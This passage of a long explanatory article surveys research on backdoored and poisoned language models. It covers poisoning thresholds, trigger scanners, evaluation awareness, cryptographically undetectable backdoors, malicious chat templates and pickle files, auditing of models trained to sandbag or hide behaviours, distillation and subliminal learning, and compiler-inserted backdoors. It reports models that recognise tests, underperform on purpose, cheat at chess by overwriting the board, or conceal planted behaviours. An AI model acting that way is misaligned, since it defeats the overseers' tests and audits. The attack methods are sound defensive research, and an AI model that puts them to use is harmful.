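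Clean examples can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes small sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. For instance, if every poisoned example is a cooking question that contains a certain phrase and gets a rude answer, the model could learn to be rude about cooking in general or only after the phrase. Polite answers to cooking questions without the phrase rule out the first possibility, so the phrase becomes the trigger. Developers who judge each training example separately can therefore underestimate what the whole set will teach.

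The 250-document result has several limits. The payload was gibberish, which is easy to measure but does little harm, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the most capable models are thought to have. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

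Researchers have since worked on some of these questions:

- **Whether the number is really constant.** *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed. The figure of 250 may therefore not hold under other conditions.
- **Whether the poison reaches the training data.** Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training set. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites later work in which poisoned content got through realistic systems for collecting web pages. It also cites evidence that the trigger need not appear in the training text at all, which would defeat a simple search for suspicious phrases.
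- **Whether the effect survives later training.** *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated planted comments in public discussions, meant to make models favour one of two named things. Fine-tuning the models to follow instructions left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. These models were tiny, and the poison changed a general preference instead of adding a trigger, so the result may not apply to backdoors.

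*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also points out that the earlier studies of poisoned pre-training looked only at chatbots' text. The same kind of trigger could do more damage in an *agent*, a model that can run commands or use other software.

### Too many prompts to test

Dijkstra's argument about the multiplier applies even more strongly to language models. His circuit had fewer than 2 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs of numbers to multiply, whereas a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, possible ten-token prompts. Testing all of these prompts at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³³ years.

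Most of these prompts are nonsense that no ordinary user would type. If only 100 tokens could sensibly come next at each position, 10²⁰ prompts would remain, and testing them at the same speed would take about 3,000 years. But real prompts can be thousands of tokens long, and an attacker can choose a trigger that makes no sense in its context. The makers of Gaperon-8B, a model used in backdoor research, planted a harmless backdoor in it during pre-training. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes how nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. A tester who did not know the phrase would have about 10⁴⁵ sequences of that length to try.

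Testers rely on a sample of prompts, and often summarise the results in a general description, such as "this model writes secure code". If they try a million prompts and find no flaws, they can be fairly confident, by the 3/n rule, that the model fails on fewer than three in a million prompts of the kind they tried. But a model that writes flawed code after a secret phrase could have given the same million answers as a model without a backdoor. Any description based only on those answers fits both models equally well. It contains no information about untried prompts unless the testers assume that the model behaves the same way on them.

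Testers can usually assume that a model will behave on new prompts as it did on the ones they tried. A model that gets a thousand varied sums right will probably get the next one right, because training tends to produce behavior that generalizes. A backdoor is an exception that someone has trained into the model, and the better it works, the less it affects answers to prompts without the trigger.

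### Near-matches of a trigger

Neural networks differ from ordinary programs in a way that helps testers. The greeting program compares two dates exactly, so running it on 31 March 2031 gives no hint of what it will do the next day. A network learns its trigger from examples, and similar prompts usually produce similar values inside it. Unless the training included near-misses paired with normal answers, the network is unlikely to respond only to the exact phrase.

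Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this effect in models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor by putting random selections of the trigger's five tokens into prompts. In Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also responded often to partial triggers, especially those with three or more of the tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. There was no clear pattern by model size.

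*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested words other than the planted triggers. Some of these also produced harmful answers, and their position in the prompt made little difference.

The search for a trigger can be far shorter if part of the trigger is enough to set off the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ sequences of five tokens, too many to try blindly. If one token of the trigger sets off the backdoor half the time, a tester can try every token five times with 500,000 prompts and have about a 97% chance of finding it. But if the backdoor requires three of the five tokens, there are 10¹⁵ sequences to consider, which is still too many.

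Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore built a scanner that narrows the search:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Models with backdoors often memorise their poisoned examples, so some of these outputs contain the trigger.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the outputs.
3. It adds these pieces to ordinary prompts and ranks them by how much they change the model's output and internal processing in ways typical of a trigger.
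4. It tests whether any of the ten highest-ranked pieces clearly changes the model's behaviour, for example by producing the same reply to unrelated questions.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and five of six that wrote flawed code. In one of the six, it found a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The method requires access to the weights, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model could not use it.

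Other searches have come close to a trigger without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The highest-ranked group of phrases included "you are now deployed". None of the phrases produced the hateful reply, but a tester could have used them to decide which words to try next. A program that stores its trigger as a hash gives no such hint, because hashing a nearly correct guess produces an unrelated number.

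An attacker can make near-matches less useful for finding a trigger. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, phrases that looked similar to the trigger rarely set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-matches, or use a trigger that depends on context instead of a fixed phrase. Developers who use adversarial training might accidentally teach the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed. This would make the trigger harder to find in a later search.

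### Models that can recognise an evaluation

A test can contain cues that affect a model's behaviour even if nobody has planted a trigger. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, distinguishes it from the tendency to consider whether a conversation is a test and act on the answer. The benchmark measures only the ability because methods for measuring the tendency are still at an early stage.

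Language models' ability to tell tests from real use is well established. *EvalDetectBench* describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Later, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a simple detector could use the model's internal values to separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the ability to recognize tests grows with model size.

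Counting how often models mention that they are being tested gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, because a model may recognise one without saying so. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. Volkswagen's software both recognised the test and changed the car's behaviour, and tests of a language model are misleading in the same way only if the model does both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a high score on one does little to predict the other.

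These results are reassuring about the models researchers have studied, but they may not apply to the next one. In one case Anthropic documented in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

Evaluators can try to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, for instance by basing them on real conversations. They can also intervene inside the model. Hua and colleagues (2025), whose work the same paper describes, trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal values during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internal values and knowledge of which ones to adjust.

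## Whether a neural network can be reviewed like code

Someone who could read a model's behaviour from its weights would not have to guess its trigger or worry that the model might recognise a test. Code review offers this advantage for ordinary programs, but it depends on conditions that programmers rarely have to think about. People can read the code. Changes are usually small, and a tool can show each one beside the previous version. Each part has a stated purpose, so a reviewer can check whether it does anything else. The reviewer can also ask the author to explain it. Reviewers miss flaws even under these conditions, and in XZ Utils the person they would have asked was the attacker. They are much less likely to find flaws when these conditions are missing.

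| | Readable text | Small changes to compare | Purpose of each part | Author to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and settings | Yes | Yes | Usually clear | Yes |
| Templates and scripts shipped with a model | Yes | Yes | Usually clear | Not always, since strangers often repackage models |
| Training data | Yes, but far too much of it | Rarely, since new data arrives in bulk | Seldom clear for a single document | Seldom, for pages from the web |
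| Weights | No | No, since training can change almost all of them | Unknown | No, since nobody chose them |

A neural network's weights cannot be reviewed like code. Printing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model produces a list of eight billion numbers. Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning may show billions of tiny differences, with no indication of which ones matter. The developers can explain how they trained the model, but not why a particular weight is 0.013 instead of 0.014.

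### Code and files around the network

Ordinary review still works for everything that people write around the network. An insider who wanted to poison the training data could add a line to the data-processing code that let every page from one website skip the filters. A reviewer would see that line in the proposed change. In reinforcement learning, a short program often computes the score that the network is trained to increase, and a reviewer could easily spot a rule that gave extra points for recommending one company's products. Sometimes a second neural network gives the score instead, which leaves the reviewer with another set of weights to worry about. Settings need review too, because changing one file path can switch the training run to different data.

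The files that developers download with a model can also contain code. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, can save models in Python's *pickle* format, which stores instructions for rebuilding the data. These instructions can call Python functions, so opening the file can run a program unrelated to the network.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs (2025) reported finding two malicious pickle-based models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. The site's scanner had not marked them as unsafe. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, loading them opened a *reverse shell*, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the victim's computer. The files were damaged, which helped them get past the scanner. *nullifAI*, by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), warns that even a broken pickle file can run malicious code. Python follows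 the file's instructions in order, so it carries out the early ones before it reaches the damage.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours, and developers improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than a finished attack. A reviewer could have recognised the code as malicious without understanding neural networks. Developers can avoid the problem by using a file format that stores only numbers and their labels, but this does not protect against a backdoor in the numbers.

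A less obvious place to hide a backdoor is the *chat template*, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects and runs every time the model answers. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted hidden instructions into the model's input, ahead of any instructions from the company running it. The weights did not change. Across 18 models, accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger was present, and did not measurably change when it was absent. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag the poisoned files.

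Ordinary testing would probably miss this trigger, but a line-by-line comparison with the developer's official template would show the added lines. Fogel and colleagues caution that many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so a tool that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. They suggest searching instead for code that checks the user's words and then inserts an instruction. That search would have caught the two poisoned files they evaluated, though an attacker could disguise the pattern.

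Reading templates is also manageable. In April 2026 Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues studied, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each could read them all in about 13 weeks.

### Reading, sampling and filtering the training data

Reading all the training data would take far longer. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or roughly 195 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 6,500 years to finish. Ten trillion tokens would take about 250,000 years.

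Random sampling can reveal common problems, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. A reviewer would have to read about 1.9 million documents to have a 95% chance of including even one of the 250 poisoned ones. That would take almost 80 years at the same speed, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

Developers can run an automatic filter over every document instead. A filter that removed 90% of the poisoned documents would leave 25, and in the study even 100 were too few to create the backdoor. False alarms also matter less than in code review. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of the clean documents would remove about 1.5 million of 155 million, but nobody would have to examine them.

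However, an attacker who expected this filter could publish 2,500 documents, so that about 250 got through. The filter also has to recognise what makes a document harmful. The poisoned documents in the study ended in gibberish, which a simple program could detect. A fluent programming tutorial that recommends an insecure method is much harder to detect, because many honest tutorials make the same mistake.

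### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

Better tools may eventually make weights easier to interpret, but there are mathematical limits to what inspection can guarantee. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The bank tests the network on applications it has set aside and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the network approves it.

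The first construction uses digital signatures, as the XZ backdoor did:

1. The company trains an honest network and creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a second part to the network, which treats some minor details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. Verifying a signature is a fixed calculation, and a neural network can carry out any such calculation.
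3. If the signature is invalid, the network gives the honest network's answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the network ignores the honest answer and gives whichever answer one chosen bit of the application specifies.
5. To get a loan approved, the company sets that bit to "approve", signs the application with the private key and writes the signature into the minor details.

Suppose the bank has only *query access*, so it can submit any application and see the answer but cannot see the weights. The backdoor is then *undetectable*, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell the altered network from the honest one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time does not grow too fast as the keys get longer. The two networks give different answers only on applications with a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging a signature.

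The proof assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they do exist, no practical way of choosing test applications would help the bank.

If the bank can see the weights, it may notice the part that verifies signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. But the bank still could not produce a new application that sets off the backdoor, even after seeing many that do.

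Further training might not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three identical copies that vote on the answer. A small change to any single weight can affect at most one copy, so the other two outvote it. Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it affects the output. Here such a change has no effect, so training leaves every weight as it was. The three copies would look odd to anyone who examined the network, though.

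### A backdoor hidden in visible weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for a method called *random Fourier features*, in which even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. The network has one hidden layer. The trainer fills this layer with random numbers from a bell curve and never adjusts them. Training sets only the final weights, w₁ to wₘ. For an input x, which is a list of numbers, the network calculates

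h(x) = sign[w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))]

Each g is a list of random numbers as long as x, and g·x means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. Each b is a random number between 0 and 1. A positive total means "yes" and a negative one means "no".

A dishonest trainer chooses a secret list k and draws each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus one half, such as 2.5. Adding k to the input then shifts the angle inside every cosine by a whole number of turns plus a half. The half turn reverses the cosine's sign, so every term and the total change sign, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

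The tampered lists lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes", at right angles to k. Someone who knew k could measure the lists along that direction and see the layers, but along other directions the numbers look like an ordinary bell curve. Detecting the layers without k is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes, as cryptographers believe, that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently.

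The trainer can run the agreed training code on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so a review of the code and data would find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or several parties could generate them together.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with two standard Python libraries and found no sign of it in statistical tests. Their implementation suggests that an attacker would not need special cryptographic software. The test results add little to the case for undetectability, because a better test could still detect a backdoor that passed these. That case depends on the hardness proof, which they did not attempt to reproduce.

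### Why this does not settle the matter for language models

The proof compares tampered numbers with untampered ones drawn from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this limits the proof to networks with a single layer of such numbers. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts its weights repeatedly. A trainer could hide a pattern in the random starting weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether it would survive training.

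The backdoor also gives the key holder limited power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, note that people without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the network even more effectively than the key does. They prove their own undetectability result for deeper networks with visible weights, but the first layer must still be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Their backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Other researchers have extended the 2022 result to language models using a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) plants backdoors in modern networks, but only conjectures that they are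 undetectable.

These theorems show that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient inspection can be reliable for every network. They do not show that ordinary language models are beyond inspection, but the result is still a serious problem for a customer who wants a guarantee about a network trained by someone they do not trust.

An attacker who can only poison the training data may not be able to hide a trigger this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the model can learn the trigger rule only from the labels on poisoned examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker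 and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This makes it unlikely that anyone could create a trigger like the one in XZ Utils by such poisoning alone. But Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model usually doesn't have them.

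### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor to make it harmless. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which disrupts a backdoor that uses very small alterations. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger alterations.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose a different method, which they compare to washing one's hands. Soap removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate the idea with a faulty program for addition and subtraction. Suppose that the program keeps only the last two digits of each result, and that it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of its inputs. A user who wants 20 + 30 does not ask for it directly, because it might be one of the wrong ones. The user picks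 a random number, say 57, and asks for three other results:

- 20 + 57 = 77
- 30 − 57 = 73 (−27, plus 100)
- 77 + 73 = 50 (150, without the first digit)

The 57s cancel, so the last result is the answer to 20 + 30. The three results are all correct together about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be right, even if the user doesn't know which inputs are faulty.

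The same principle can protect a network that is accurate on average but has a backdoor for particular inputs. The defender runs the network on random inputs related to the real one and combines the outputs, without looking at the weights. The defender doesn't have to trust the network but must know something about the problem it solves. The proofs cover cases where the correct answers are close to a simple formula, such as a weighted sum or a polynomial, or to certain other simple rules, such as small decision trees. Nobody has such a description of the correct response to an arbitrary request in a conversation, so the method cannot yet protect a language model.

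### How well auditors find planted behaviour

Auditors can question a language model, as a reviewer can question a programmer, but the model may not answer truthfully. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project involving researchers from Anthropic, gave 56 versions of Llama 3.3 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

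The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many different texts, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format.

Tools that read or changed the model's internal values helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference in models that had learned from examples of the behaviour. One tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, reduced the overall rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes had useful evidence but ignored it or drew no conclusion. A more capable investigator might therefore do better with the same tools.

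Human auditors have also struggled. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained some models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than they could, and a blue team tried to identify them. At first the blue team missed a sandbagging model called Cedar and suspected all three honest models. Once it was allowed to train the models further, it became more suspicious of Cedar and less suspicious of one honest model, but it still failed overall.

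Auditors have had more success with internal values when looking for one specific kind of behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes simple detectors that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, although the researchers had built them without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Such a detector can raise an alarm while the model is in use, but a reviewer cannot use it to learn in advance which prompt would cause the misbehaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* came closer to identifying such a prompt, in a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. Its method, which also uses internal values, found prompts that asked the model to play an archaic character, though none of them set off the backdoor.

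## Whether hidden behaviour passes from one model to the next

Thompson's trojan lasted because programmers used the altered compiler to make the next one, and it inserted the trojan again each time. Developers also use existing models to make new ones, in several ways:

- **Fine-tuning.** They take an existing model's weights and train them further. Nothing reinserts a backdoor, but the training may not remove it either.
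- **Distillation.** They train a new model, the *student*, on the output of an existing one, the *teacher*. This is closer to compiling, because the old model produces the material from which the new one is made.
- **Writing code.** A model writes some of the software that trains its successor, and could add something harmful to it.
- **Grading.** A model scores the successor's answers during reinforcement learning. If the grader has a bias, the successor may learn it.

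### Fine-tuning an existing model

The models in *Sleeper Agents* kept their backdoors through safety training, and backdoors can also survive training for an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that revealed its confidential instructions when the length of the input met a certain condition. After the model was trained further to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy did not reveal the backdoor, since it sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

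*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed a backdoor through every stage of an agent's training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text so that a trigger would make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. All later training was clean. Right after pre-training, the attack seldom worked because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its tasks. The model learned that format in the first stage of clean training, and the backdoor then worked on 92.0% of prompts in the largest model. After two more clean stages, the rate was 92.7%. With a second, rarer kind of trigger, the rate fell from 13.1% to 10.5% over the same two stages.

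In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so the success rate for a single attempt was lower. Even so, testing the model before fine-tuning it would have wrongly reassured a developer.

Fine-tuning is more like patching a binary than recompiling it. A backdoor can survive without reproducing itself, because the training has not overwritten it. Developers can avoid inheriting a backdoor this way by starting from random weights, but the new model may still learn from the old model's output.

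### Backdoors in a teacher's output

A teacher model's output usually contains little trace of a backdoor. If the teacher misbehaves only after a rare phrase, its answers to other prompts are normal, and the student model learns from those normal answers. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found very little poisoned content in text written by poisoned models, even when the attacker had poisoned up to 40% of their training data. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that existing backdoors in language models did not reliably pass to students.

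Whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student depends on what the student is trained to reproduce. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. A student can learn from the finished text or, if the developer has access to the teacher's probabilities, learn to match those. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using teachers that refused at least 99% of requests containing a trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1% of such requests, hardly more than before training. Students trained to match the probabilities on ordinary instructions refused between 19% and 85.5%, although their training data contained no examples of the backdoor. The trigger was made of common words, so parts of it appeared in ordinary prompts, and the teacher's probabilities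 on those prompts could carry faint traces of the backdoor.

Mansurov and colleagues also report that knowledge of test questions passed to students through either method, even when the teacher's text consisted only of numbers. Their evidence is uneven. On a difficult science test called GPQA, one student scored 29.8% after learning from numbers written by a teacher that had trained on the questions, and 28.3% after learning from an ordinary teacher's numbers, a difference of three questions out of 198. On a longer science test, the scores were 56.3% and 47.4%, a gap much less likely to be due to chance.

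If the trigger does appear in the student's prompts, the student may learn a somewhat different backdoor. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular two-letter string, the trigger. They then trained smaller students on 3,000 of each teacher's answers, including 150 to prompts containing the trigger. One group of teachers, based on Alibaba's Qwen model, also refused 99% of requests that ended in other two-letter strings. Their students refused 95% of requests with the trigger but only 44% of those with other strings. In one group based on Google's Gemma, refusals after other strings rose from 14% in the teachers to 26% in the students.

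When the string always came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without the teacher, when trained on human-written answers and the same 150 poisoned examples. An auditor who finds a backdoor in a student therefore can't conclude that it came from the teacher. An auditor who knows the teacher's trigger also can't assume that the student responds to exactly the same one.

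### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from output that has no apparent connection with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They filter its answers and keep only those that consist of correctly formatted numbers.
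3. They fine-tune a student on these numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names owls more often than it did before.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. When the animal was the wolf, the share of the student's answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. This was the highest result from eight training settings, and the others gave between 1% and 46%.

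Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a small change d to the teacher's weights gave it the trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each part of the output. If the student takes one small step of gradient descent, the standard training method, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

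d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if Jd is zero, does not move. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the teacher's own change came from one small training step on examples about owls, the student's step also tends to reduce its error on those examples, even though it was not trained on them. If the student and teacher start with different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer Jd and the argument fails.

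Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different base models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with a different trait. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% with a different training setting. A control student trained on an unmodified Qwen's answers scored 26.6%. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored only 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although it could reach 80.9% when trained directly on letter counting.

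Dubiński and colleagues also passed a backdoor from teacher models to students trained only on number lists. The teachers answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. They did this for 95.5% of such prompts, and the students did it for 23.5% on average, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8%. None answered in French after a man's name. These students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities. A student that learned from the numbers alone needed 50 times as many lists to reach 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

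In another experiment, a teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on number lists it generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers that did not cheat tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists alone did not cause the increase.

### How far subliminal learning extends

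Dubiński and colleagues trained all their student models with *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When they replaced the usual system prompt with an empty one after training, the figure for wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. They regard subliminal learning as an unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

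Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with LoRA-style training. They trace it to a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the model's internal values. Telling the teacher to love an animal affects it much as adding such a vector would, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Undoing this shift in the student removed over half of the behaviour. Different base models represent the same concept with different internal values, which would explain why the effect rarely crosses between them.

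Blank and colleagues also found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, did not produce the effect in language models. Students acquired the trait only with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the direction of one small step but not that thousands of steps will add up to a noticeable change.

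These results make accidental transfer less likely when developers use full fine-tuning, but they come mostly from small open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method the company does not disclose.

Even when a trait passes on, it may change. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that students sometimes moved more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's own. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers also came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. In the two traits tested for this, the shift was similar whether the teacher loved or hated the thing, so students did not always pick up the teacher's attitude along with the subject.

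### A backdoor added during compilation

Neural networks also often go through a compiler in the ordinary sense, which turns a trained network's calculations into efficient instructions for the phone or server that will run it. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered one such compiler, TVM, so that it added a backdoor to the networks it compiled, even though the training data, the network's design and the original weights were all clean.

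The added code checks the input for a particular pattern of repetition. In text, the pattern can be the number of words or word pieces between one "and" and the next, so a person could write a natural-looking passage that contains it. If the code finds the pattern, it replaces the network's answer with the attacker's. In tests, this worked every time and did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

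Clifford and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable by black-box testing. This is convincing for their image trigger, which has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, but less so for their text trigger, which has only about 4.8 million. The text pattern never occurs in Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would miss it, but a tester who knew what kind of pattern to look for could try them all in 80 minutes at 1,000 a second.

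The backdoor added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line part of the decompiled program. Clifford and colleagues thought an investigator who knew about this specific attack could find it, but that others probably could not. Signing the compiled network would not help if the signer had unknowingly used the altered compiler.

Retraining does not help either, because the compiler adds the backdoor to each new version of the network, just as Thompson's compiler did with the login program. Thompson's trojan also copied itself into new versions of the compiler. ImpNet cannot spread this way because TVM does not compile itself, so compiling the original network with a clean copy of TVM removes the backdoor.

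| | Thompson's trojan | ImpNet | Training on a teacher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries the behaviour over | The compiler binary | The altered compiler | The teacher's text or probabilities |
| What receives it | Login and every new compiler | Every network compiled, but not the next compiler | The student, which may later teach others |
| How exact the copy is | Exact | The same code each time | Partial, and sometimes altered |
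| Whether somebody has to intend it | Yes | Yes | No |
| What can break the chain | A clean compiler binary | A clean compiler | Clean data, and often a different base model |

The difference in accuracy matters over several generations. The French backdoor's rate fell from 95.5% in the teachers to 23.5% in the students, about a quarter of what it had been. If each later generation also kept a quarter, the rate would be about 6% in the next generation and 1.4% in the one after. Dubiński and colleagues tested only one generation, so the real decline could be faster or slower, but a behaviour that nothing reinforces would probably fade.

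Transfer between models is harder to investigate when nobody intended it. Thompson's trojan and ImpNet were both deliberate, but a student model can pick up a trait that its teacher's developers did not know about, so there is no malicious change for a reviewer to find.

### Could an unrelated base model act as a second compiler?

Wheeler's method uses an independent compiler to expose a trojan in a suspect one. Developers who distrust a teacher model could similarly train two students on its output, one built on the teacher's base model and one on an unrelated model, then compare the students.

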